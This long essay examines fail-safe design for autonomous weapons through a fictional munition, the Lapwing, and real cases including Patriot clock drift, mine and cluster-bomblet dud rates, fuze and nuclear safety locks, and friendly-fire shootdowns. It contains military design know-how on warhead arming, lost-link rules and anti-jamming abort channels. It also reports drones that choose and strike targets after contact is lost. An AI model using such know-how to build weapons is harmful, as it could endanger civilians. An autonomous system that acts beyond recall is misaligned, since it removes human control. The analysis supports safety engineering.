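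A restart during the dive makes the greatest demands on the hardware. If it takes 4 seconds, the Lapwing covers 200 m while its main computer is down. Software that isn't running can't turn off the warhead, so the circuit has to do it. The designers could have the processor send a pulse every 20 milliseconds to keep the warhead live, and have the circuit open after 100 milliseconds without a pulse, turning the warhead off. The Lapwing also needs a small separate autopilot to pull it out of the dive.

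A lost link differs from the other failures in the table because it can happen when everything on board works. The munition can still navigate, recognise the truck and attack it, but nobody can call it off.

### When the radio goes silent

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 lists "communications degradation" as a possible cause of failure but sets no separate rule for a lost link. The directive's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If the link is lost, only the weapon's own equipment can do that.

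If the weapon aborts whenever it loses contact, anyone with a jammer can stop it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable targets within a radius of 200 to 300 m. A diving Lapwing crosses the last 300 m in 6 seconds, but an abort rule would make every truck with such a jammer safe from it. The weapon can also lose contact without any enemy action. Hills and buildings block signals, and Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said that Ukrainian jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones.

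If a weapon is programmed to continue its mission when it loses contact with its operators, nobody can recall it if a ceasefire begins, refugees enter the area where it may attack or friendly troops capture the truck it is targeting.

One middle course is a time limit. The following comparison uses invented numbers for 1,000 missions on which the link drops just as the Lapwing enters the box:

- Every box contains a truck. A full 20-minute search destroys 400 of the trucks, and a 5-minute search destroys 150.
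- One person on the army's own side dies for every 50 trucks that survive, because their radars help to shoot down aircraft.
- A full search leads to 5 wrong strikes. One is the ordinary error that the army tolerates, and 4 happen because an abort order can't get through.
- A 5-minute search leads to an average of 0.5 wrong strikes, because it is shorter and the commander's information is still fresh.
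- Each wrong strike kills 3 people.

| What silence means | Trucks surviving | Deaths they cause | Wrong strikes | Deaths they cause | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort at once | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Continue for 5 minutes | 850 | 17 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| Continue to the end | 600 | 12 | 5 | 15 | 27 |

The 5-minute limit is best only if every 100 surviving trucks lead to between 1 and about 5 deaths. It is better to abort at once if they lead to fewer, and to continue to the end if they lead to more. An army is unlikely to know the number that precisely.

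The total also counts a pilot and a bus passenger equally, even though the commander has a separate legal duty to take feasible precautions to protect the passenger. The number of jammed missions would not stay at 1,000, because an army that always aborts when jammed gives its enemy a strong reason to jam every mission.

Designers can combine the time limit with other measures. The Lapwing could climb or back away by half a kilometre to get out of range of a small jammer, send its question and return. It could also narrow its task when the link drops, for example by attacking only within 300 m of where scouts last saw the truck.

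The army could also give the abort order its own channel. A live picture might need a million bits per second, while an abort order needs perhaps 100 bits, which a transmitter could spread over 10 seconds. At the same power, each bit of the order would carry 100,000 times as much energy as each bit of the picture, so a jammer would need roughly 100,000 times as much power to drown it out. The order would need a secret code so that the enemy couldn't fake it. The drawback is that the order would take 10 seconds to send, which is nearly as long as the dive.

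Another middle course is to set a commit point. Silence stops the attack, or at least prevents a new one, until the weapon reaches that point, after which it carries on regardless. In the table, the Lapwing's commit point is the start of its dive, so it flies beyond recall for at most 12 seconds after starting its last checks of the ground around the truck.

### Lost links over Ukraine

Many drones in Ukraine have a commit point called lock-on. CSIS describes how it works in the VGI-9, a widely used guidance module for small drones that a pilot flies by video:

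1. The pilot steers towards the target area and watches a display of signal strength and interference.
2. If jamming builds up, the pilot switches on "cruise control". The drone holds its height, speed and direction until it has flown out of the jammed area.
3. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on.
4. The drone flies into the target without further input. If the link is still working, the pilot can make small corrections to the aim.

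CSIS calls cruise control a fail-safe because the drone doesn't crash when the signal drops, so "safe" here refers to the mission. For people underneath, a drone that keeps flying through jamming is closer to fail-operational, meaning that it continues to operate after a failure.

Other drones follow a similar pattern. In an attack near the Russian border, jammers stopped two ordinary drones before a crew tried a Bumblebee, an AI-guided model, according to a New York Times account reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Once a Bumblebee has locked on, it can continue its attack even if it loses all contact, according to *NYT*, Charter97's summary of the newspaper's reporting. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems by November 2025, some of them in thousands of drones. Russia uses the technology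 too. Ukraine's stated rule is that a human must make any decision to strike.

People whom CSIS interviewed in several military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. These are estimates from users and makers, and part of the gain comes from steering better than a tired pilot. Even so, an army that has seen these figures won't readily choose a drone that aborts its attack when the signal drops.

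Lock-on also limits how long the drone flies beyond recall. ZIR, another Ukrainian module, locks on from 1 km away, which a drone flying at 100 km an hour covers in 36 seconds. The pilot has seen the target just before lock-on, but somebody could still walk up to the target in that time. The software may also move the aim. A pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that if he marks a point some way off a vehicle, his system recognises the vehicle and corrects towards it. This helps when the vehicle is alone, but if an ambulance is parked nearby, the software could choose that instead, and the pilot can't correct it if the link has dropped.

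Some newer drones can choose a target after they have lost contact. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* quotes George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, as saying that the Hornet can recognise and select a truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to its pilot. The pilot's last decision is then about an area instead of a target, as with the Lapwing. Euromaidan Press (2026) observes that a $1.5 million jammer built to cut a drone's link has no effect on drones that don't need one.

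The most extreme case is also the least certain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that, in a test around mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones cut their own link by design, then searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Kyiv has not confirmed this. Small Wars Journal points out that such claims are hard to check because a weapon without a link may leave no video or operator log. The Lapwing's users, who are supposed to confirm what ten munitions hit before launching more, would have the same problem under jamming and would need another way to check.

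These accounts don't show how common such drones are. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that both sides were struggling with drones that use machine learning. The Russian Tyuvik, for example, could strike without contact with an operator, but only after an operator had picked the target.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI system exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The Insider reports that operators had sent the drone to that station and that it selected its own target on the final stretch, apparently after training to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and didn't reach its target, but its warhead still went off. A working link to the operators might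 not have saved anyone, since they had chosen the petrol station.

### When holding fire kills

The Lapwing's safe states nearly all involve giving up the attack. For a weapon that defends people, giving up can be the worst outcome.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 Americans and wounding 97 other people. Alpha Battery, a Patriot air defence unit, was guarding the nearby air base but fired no Patriots, as the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to how the software handled time.

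After a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where the missile should appear next and searches only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software converted the count into seconds using 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

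`100 hours × 36,000 ticks per hour × 0.000000095 s = 0.34 s`

A Scud moves so fast that a third of a second matters a great deal.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m |

A shift of 55 m was 20% of the range gate. After about 20 hours of running, the shift reached 50% and the system could no longer track a Scud. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar searched the wrong place and detected no target.

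The Patriot's designers expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours and to shoot at aircraft flying up to about twice the speed of sound. In Saudi Arabia it guarded fixed sites for days on end against missiles that flew more than twice as fast. Its operating envelope should have included a limit on running time, but no one had told the crews what that limit was.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing the 20% shift after 8 hours. It released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, without saying how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents described in *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle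 Times, 1991). According to GAO, it arrived in Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack.

A restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error by setting the clock back to zero. Restarting every 8 hours would have taken less than 5 minutes a day and kept the shift to 55 m or less. The battery would then have had a chance to fire at the Scud, though it might still have missed.

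### Defensive guns and attacking munitions

If a missile travels at 300 metres per second and a ship's radar detects it 5 km away, the ship's gun has about 17 seconds to shoot it down. A computer that needs a minute to restart won't recover in time, so the gun needs a second one already running. If a sensor fails, the gun should switch to another sensor or let the crew aim, and stop firing only if neither is possible.

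A Lapwing that aborts its mission usually wastes one munition, and the army can send another the next day. It also flies far from anyone who could repair it, over ground that other people use. A gun on a ship at sea covers a small area with few bystanders, and its crew can switch it off when the ship enters port. Designers should therefore lean towards fail-operational behaviour for the gun and fail-safe behaviour for the Lapwing.

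The mission can reverse these defaults. A ship's gun that keeps firing on a doubtful radar picture is dangerous when friendly helicopters are landing on the deck. If rescue helicopters must cross the Lapwing's box in ten minutes, leaving a radar truck intact may get people killed. A commander could reasonably choose between two or three lost-link settings before launch, as long as testers have tried each one.

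### Crashes and silent wrong answers

The table of safe states applies only to faults that the weapon's equipment detects. Designers have several ways to detect faults, but each misses some.

| Check | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog timer | The software must reset a counter several times a second, or the counter restarts the processor | Software that runs on time but gives wrong answers |
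| Range check | The software rejects impossible readings, such as a Lapwing flying at 900 metres per second | Readings that are wrong but possible |
| Comparison | Two clocks, sensors or processors must agree, or two out of three outvote the other | Errors that they share |
| Known-answer test | The recogniser labels stored pictures between real ones | Mistakes on pictures unlike the stored ones |
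| Trend recording | A recorder logs the gap between each prediction and what the sensor then finds | Sudden faults, and trends that nobody examines |

A crash is fairly easy to handle because the processor stops, the watchdog timer runs out within a fraction of a second, and the weapon enters its safe state. A silent fault instead produces a wrong answer that looks ordinary, and the rest of the software acts on it. UNIDIR likewise warns that a failed weapon may go on working, but "in a very altered way", and that the parts of a complex system share so many connections that people may not be able to tell which one has failed. If the Lapwing's camera indicates a radar truck but its receiver detects no signal, for example, either could be at fault, or the truck's radar may be off.

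Most of these checks would have missed the Patriot's fault. The computer was running normally, so a watchdog timer would not have stopped it. After 100 hours the clock was wrong by only about one part in a million, which no range check would reject. A second Patriot computer switched on at the same moment would have made the same error, so comparing the two would not have revealed it. An independent clock that stored time in another way could have exposed the error.

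Trend recording exposed the clock error in Israel. American commanders also had portable recorders, but left them off for fear that they might shut the system down unexpectedly. An unexpected shutdown at Dhahran would have been dangerous for a minute or two, but it would also have cleared the error by resetting the clock.

Engineers can turn some silent faults into crashes on purpose. In a common arrangement, two processors run the same program side by side, and the pair shuts down as soon as their results differ. This catches a damaged memory chip but not a programming mistake, because both copies contain it. For the Lapwing's recogniser, the designers would have to rely on known-answer tests and on comparing the camera with the receiver.

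Suppose the recogniser fails on 1 mission in 100 and these checks catch 90% of the failures. The Lapwing then keeps searching with a faulty recogniser on 1 mission in 1,000, and its safe states offer no protection. Stricter checks that caught 99% would reduce this to 1 mission in 10,000. But if they also reported a fault on 1 healthy mission in 20, the army would lose about 50 munitions in every 1,000 to false alarms. It may well accept that loss for the Lapwing. On a ship's gun, the same checks should alert the crew and bring in the spare computer, because a false alarm that shut the gun down could leave the ship undefended against an incoming missile.

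## How well self-destruct and other built-in safeguards have worked

The Lapwing is fictional, so nobody can measure how often its safe states would work. But real weapons have long had parts designed to make them harmless. People have gone back to battlefields and counted the failures in two kinds of weapon, scattered mines and cluster bomblets.

### Torpedoes that miss

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII requires torpedoes to become harmless when they miss. A torpedo can meet this requirement by flooding and sinking at the end of its run. The convention also requires drifting naval mines that explode on contact to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and anchored ones to become harmless as soon as they break loose.

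The convention applies only if every country in a war has joined it. According to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. The convention sets no acceptable failure rate, so it doesn't settle whether a type of torpedo that stays live after one in fifty misses is legal.

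### Mines with a timer and a battery

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft and for those laid by hand outside marked and guarded areas. Manufacturers must design and build these mines so that at most 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

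The second figure depends on two mechanisms. A timer blows up the mine, and if the timer fails, the battery that the mine needs to explode runs down. If timers fail as often as the protocol allows, battery rundown has to disable 99 out of every 100 mines whose timers failed.

`0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001`

Out of 10,000 mines, 1,000 would remain live after 30 days and 10 after 120 days.

The two mechanisms can share some parts safely. If a battery is dead from the start, an electronic timer that runs on it will never go off, but the mine can't explode either. A broken connection that stops the timer and keeps the battery from draining would be much worse, because the mine could still explode. The 1 in 100 therefore has to hold among the mines whose timers have failed, which may be more prone to other faults than mines in general.

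The US Department of Defense claimed far higher reliability than the protocol requires. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) lists the claimed figures as 99.99% for the timer and more than 99.999% for the battery. Tests of almost 67,000 mines left none live. If failures were independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 mine in 22,000 stays live under test conditions.

American forces used about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the claimed rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977.

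The Department of Defense objected that the contractor had misidentified some of the mines. The count included 746 anti-tank mines of one type, although American forces had fired only 432 of that type. The objection is fair, but removing all 746 still leaves 1,231, about 100 times as many as the claimed failure rate implied for the whole war. The Army's 1998 field manual gave a self-destruct failure rate of 2% to 5%, which would satisfy the protocol's 10% limit but is at least 200 times the claimed rate.

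The Kuwaiti count is weaker evidence about the batteries, because an unexploded mine may have a flat battery. The contractor's staff treated the mines as live. They also told GAO that some had apparently exploded with no obvious trigger more than a year after the war, and suggested desert heat as the cause. If they were right, a mine with a flat battery no longer works as designed, but its explosive can still go off.

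### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many small bombs, or bomblets. The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. In Lebanon, Israel fired it in artillery shells that each held 49. The spin of the shell and the drag of a ribbon arm the bomblet as it falls, and it should explode on impact. If it doesn't, a slow-burning delay lit during arming should set it off a few seconds later.

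Many states regarded the M85 as the most reliable bomblet available. When British forces used it in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail to explode. In a Norwegian test in 2006, 104 of 9,408 bomblets (1.11%) failed to explode.

King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared such figures with what Israel's use of the bomblet in 2006 had left in southern Lebanon. They worked for a bomb-disposal company, Norway's defence research establishment and Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears mines. Israel had not released its firing records, so they estimated the number of bomblets from the debris:

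1. They confirmed 19 sites where M85s had landed and studied six in detail.
2. At four of the six, a clearance team searched the surface and the top 20 cm of soil, and recorded the position of every dud.
3. They counted empty shells, shell bases and craters to work out how many shells had opened over each site, and multiplied by 49.
4. They left out shells that had opened too low or not at all, because those would not show how reliable the bomblets were.

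Three sites had enough evidence for a firm figure.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

At the third site, three more shells had opened badly and left another 43 duds. Including them raises that site's failure rate to 25%, which is closer to what farmers there face.

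The sample is biased towards high dud rates because the team learned of a site only if somebody had found duds there, so King and colleagues do not present 10% as an average for the whole war. But this bias can't plausibly explain the finds if the true rate was 1%. If bomblets failed independently at that rate, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds.

### Why the tests looked so much better

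The Norwegian test range is flat, hard gravel, on which the impact fuze nearly always works, so the self-destruct mechanism got very little testing. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets armed and then failed to explode on impact, and the mechanism set off 26 of them, or 74%. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

The other 95 duds had never armed, which was the most common kind of failure in the test. The M85's self-destruct backup could not help with these because its delay can start only during arming. The delay also uses the same detonator as the impact fuze, so a bad detonator disables both.

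More powerful firing charges also cause more duds, because they make the shell spin faster and the extra force damages the bomblets. In Norway the failure rate was 0.92% with the weaker charge and 1.47% with the stronger one. Israel may have used an even stronger charge, but which one it used is unknown.

Rough handling, bad storage and soft ground all make bomblets fail more often, but they do not fully explain the roughly tenfold gap. Conditions in Lebanon were fairly good, with mostly hard ground, properly stored bomblets and gun crews who were not under fire.

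About half of the duds in Lebanon were armed, compared with 9 out of 104 in Norway. The impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism had therefore both failed in roughly 5% of all the bomblets there. If the mechanism worked three times out of four, as it did in the Norway test, the impact fuze must have failed on about one bomblet in five. Otherwise, the mechanism did much worse in Lebanon than in the test. The evidence doesn't show which happened.

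The manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, also quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counts only armed duds. But unarmed duds can explode too. Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85s in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport, and 18 blew up.

These figures are in dispute again. Lithuania has left the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions, and supporters of the weapons say better self-destruct mechanisms have reduced the danger. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), published with the original M85 study, argues that no bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. One study of one bomblet cannot prove such a general claim, but it is a good reason to demand battlefield counts for any new design rather than rely on range tests.

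### Two locks on a fuze

A fuze is the device that sets off a warhead. The American standard *MIL-STD-1316E*, which a newer edition replaced in 2017, allowed at most one fuze in a million to arm or go off before anyone deliberately started the arming sequence. For weapons fired from a tube, it allowed at most one fuze in 10,000 to arm between the start of that sequence and the weapon's exit from the tube.

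Designers meet the strict limit with at least two independent locks, each of which can prevent arming by itself. Each lock must open in response to a different physical condition, and at least one of those conditions must occur only after the weapon starts to move at launch. In an artillery shell, the shock of firing can open one lock and the spin can open the other. A dropped shell gets a jolt but hardly any spin, so the second lock stays closed.

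At a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons centre, engineers worked out how reliable each of the two locks had to be. If each lock fails once in 2,500 times, both fail together much more rarely.

`1/2,500 × 1/2,500 = 1/6,250,000`

Testing each lock takes 7,488 trials without a failure, while testing directly for a failure rate of 1 in a million takes almost 3 million. As with the Lapwing's camera and receiver, multiplying the locks' failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers have to look for anything that could open both locks, such as a fire or a badly made shared part.

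In the presentation *Proving Fuze Safety*, US Army fuze specialist Redington (2024) explains that fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism. The rule that a fuze must arm only after two different conditions are met dates from the Second World War. Accidents that killed soldiers and civilians led to most of the requirements.

The Lapwing could have one lock that opens under the acceleration of launch and another that opens after a minute of fast airflow. These would protect the crew and anyone near the munition in storage or transport, but not a bus in the box, because both locks would be open by the time the Lapwing got there. The limit of 1 in a million for the fuze therefore doesn't make the targeting software any safer.

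### Always and never

Designers of nuclear weapons must make sure that a weapon always works when its owners want it to and never goes off otherwise. The two aims conflict because every extra lock can jam. If a weapon has two locks and each opens properly 999 times out of 1,000, the locks will disable about 2 weapons in 1,000. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, recounts that the US Army resisted for this reason an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s.

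In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms, which shows that a single accident can defeat several safeguards at once. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, stayed on "safe", but engineers later pointed out that short circuits and human error had sometimes left such switches turned on during flights.

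In 1968 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, set limits that the United States still uses. Before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be no more than:

- 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions
- 1 in a million for each accident, such as a crash or a fire.

Sandia's safety engineers concluded that they could never tell from the accident record whether a weapon met these limits. By the usual calculation, confirming the second limit would take about 3 million accidents without a detonation. So they burned and damaged components to see how they failed. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers filled a room with burned circuit boards to convince visiting officials of the danger.

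The design method they developed has three principles:

- **Isolation:** a strong barrier keeps electricity and other energy away from the parts that could start a detonation.
- **Incompatibility:** the arming signal passes through the barrier only at a strong link, a tough mechanical switch that responds to a signal an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
- **Inoperability:** the weapon cannot detonate without a weak link, a part that fails early in an accident, before the barrier or the strong link gives way.

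A weak link might be a capacitor (a part that stores electric charge) that fails at a temperature the strong link easily survives. Designers place the two close together so that the same fire heats both.

No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but this is limited evidence that the safeguards work. Many of the accidents in the 1950s involved weapons whose nuclear cores were stored separately, and at Goldsboro the outcome depended on one switch. Engineers' understanding of how the modern design's parts fail is better evidence of its safety. Weaver makes a similar point by citing Richard Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

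### What software can borrow

Physical safeguards can limit a weapon whose main decisions are made by software, as long as the software can't override them. American fuze reviewers prefer a fuze to have its own sensors. If the guidance computer processes the fuze's data, that computer becomes critical to safety and is expensive to certify. In the Lapwing, separate sensors would also stop a fault in the navigation software from opening a launch lock.

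A strong link helps less, because the targeting software has to be able to send the signal that operates it. The Lapwing's warhead switch could require a pattern of 24 pulses, each long or short. A short circuit would be very unlikely to produce the right one of about 16.8 million possible patterns, but the targeting software could send it while the munition is diving at a tractor. If the separate monitor that guards the edge of the box stored half the pattern, the software and the monitor would at least both have to permit the attack.

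Passive decay carries over well to autonomous weapons. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires electrically fired fuzes to discharge their firing energy within 30 minutes after their arming life ends or the fuze fails. A resistor connected across the capacitor that stores the energy can do this simply, by constantly draining the charge.

`voltage after t seconds = starting voltage × e^(−t / RC)`

Suppose the Lapwing has a capacitor of 1 microfarad and two equal resistors in parallel that together provide 100 million ohms. RC, the resistance multiplied by the capacitance, is then 100 seconds, and the voltage falls to 5% of its starting value 5 minutes after charging stops. If one resistor breaks, this takes 10 minutes. No program has to run, but the charging must stop. The circuit that cuts the warhead's power when the processor's pulses cease should therefore cut the charger's power too.

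The arithmetic of fuze locks is harder to apply to software. A test of 10,000 fuzes samples 10,000 slightly different springs, but 10,000 Lapwings share one program and could all fail together. Hardware can have shared causes of failure too, as the M85's firing charges showed, but more than 98% of the bomblets in Norway exploded even with the stronger charge. Two software locks that use the same wrong map will open together, however rarely each failed in tests, so at least one lock should contain no software.

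Inspectors can sometimes isolate a bad batch of hardware. GAO reports, for example, that the US Army suspended one production lot of mines after it failed a reliability test. A fault in the Lapwing's software, however, would be in every lot with the same version.

Both battlefield counts were limited by poor records. The Lebanon team had to reconstruct the number of shells from scrap metal, and many American records of mine use in the Gulf War were lost, destroyed or incomplete. Amended Protocol II already requires forces that scatter mines to record the area, the number and type, the time of laying and the self-destruct period. An army could keep similar records for every Lapwing, adding its software version, its last reported position and the safe state it was supposed to enter. Clearance teams could then check the designers' promises against what they find.

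## The operator as the last safeguard

A fuze lock can keep a warhead safe until launch, but it can't prevent the software from mistaking a tractor for a radar truck. Many designers rely on a person to notice such errors and stop the weapon. That person needs enough time, a working control, and information that doesn't come from the faulty equipment.

### A time budget

Suppose one operator supervises ten Lapwings, the most the army may fly at once. A fault makes them mistake harvesters for radar trucks, and another munition begins its dive every 4 seconds. The operator needs 8 seconds to notice that something is wrong, 9 to judge what it is and 3 to send an abort order to all ten.

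`20 seconds / 4 seconds per engagement = 5 engagements`

Five munitions have begun their dives by the time the order arrives. A dive takes 12 seconds, so three have already hit something. The other two have 4 and 8 seconds left and can still pull up.

The table shows how many engagements begin at other speeds, assuming the first begins when the fault appears and the order arrives just before the next engagement is due.

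| Time the operator needs | One every 4 seconds | One every 20 seconds | One every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 75 | 15 | 5 |

No entry is 0, because an operator who reacts to the first engagement can't prevent it from starting. To stop the first strike, the operator needs an earlier warning. The Lapwing's recognition score has to stay high for 3 seconds before it dives, and it can pull up until 3 seconds before impact. If the screen shows the target from the start, the operator has 12 seconds to make the munition pull up, which is too short for someone who needs 20. The designers could make it circle for another 10 seconds before diving, but that would also give the truck more time to drive away.

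Scharre points out that slow communications can add to the delay, and if the radio link has dropped, the operator can't intervene at all. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 worried about the same shortage of time when AI recommends targets to people. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

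### Two aircraft over Iraq

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air defence system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, gives the history of the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where aircraft make the situation far more confusing, and the Army's first instructions told crews not to use automatic mode. The instructions changed in the 1991 Gulf War because crews couldn't handle each step of an engagement against a ballistic missile quickly enough.

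The Patriot's computers are meant to classify each object and show it as an icon on the crew's screen. The system also sends aircraft a coded radio challenge, and friendly aircraft should reply with the right code, according to MIT Technology Review. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the Patriot's own, and the crew fired in what they took to be self-defence. US Central Command attributed the shootdown to a faulty IFF transponder in the Tornado and said the crew had followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

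Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Some days later, radio interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked onto a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

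An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have ended the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. He has a good point. A precaution meant to give people more control had given a routine order the effect of a command to fire. The same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, and the director either didn't know or had forgotten which mode the units were in.

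The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found wider causes. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Weak data links left batteries largely isolated, without a shared picture from other radars. The Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights while the Patriots engaged 9 enemy missiles. Multiplying the number of flights by the number of Patriot fire units, which was up to about 60, gives an upper limit on encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft.

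`41,000 flights × 60 units = 2.46 million possible encounters`

Two shootdowns in 2.46 million encounters is a rate of less than one in a million. Even if the real number of encounters was a tenth of that, crews would have repeatedly seen the system treat friendly aircraft correctly. Yet 2 of the Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of its decisions to fire was wrong. A tiny error rate was enough to cause this because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

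The crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to catch such errors. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking everything in the air had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board recommended fixing IFF, creating safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not go as scripted. His account is one insider's judgement, though he had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper, 11 years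 before the shootdowns.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fourteen others at the Lohatla training ground. The gun, which should have fired only out over the range, jammed and then fired into soldiers at the guns beside it.

The cause is disputed. An army spokesman said soon afterwards that the computerised gun had jammed and then opened fire uncontrollably, and some press reports suggested a software fault. Later South African press reports said an official inquiry had blamed a mechanical fault caused by a sheared pin. Accounts differ on how long the gun fired. In one early account, an officer tried and failed to shut it down.

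Whatever the cause, the crew had almost no time. Each of the gun's two barrels fires about 550 rounds a minute, so together they fire about 18 a second. If an operator took 20 seconds to stop the gun, it would already have fired more than 360 shells, if the magazines held that many. Solid metal stops that keep the barrels from turning towards neighbouring guns would help with either kind of fault, without anyone having to react. The accident is poor evidence about the dangers of autonomous software, since software may not have contributed to it.

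### The cruiser Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

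The ship's captain, not a machine, decided to shoot, but the captain was badly mistaken about what was in the air. IFF should have identified the jets as friendly, and Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, should have helped. Both had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the people on watch did not know IFF wasn't working. A helicopter landing had also forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the launches, and the radar plane overhead also had problems.

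The two jets appeared as "unknown", and people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and missiles at the group that night, and the crew took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The two launches came about a minute apart. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes after the first report. People who respond that slowly can't stop even a slow series of mistaken shots.

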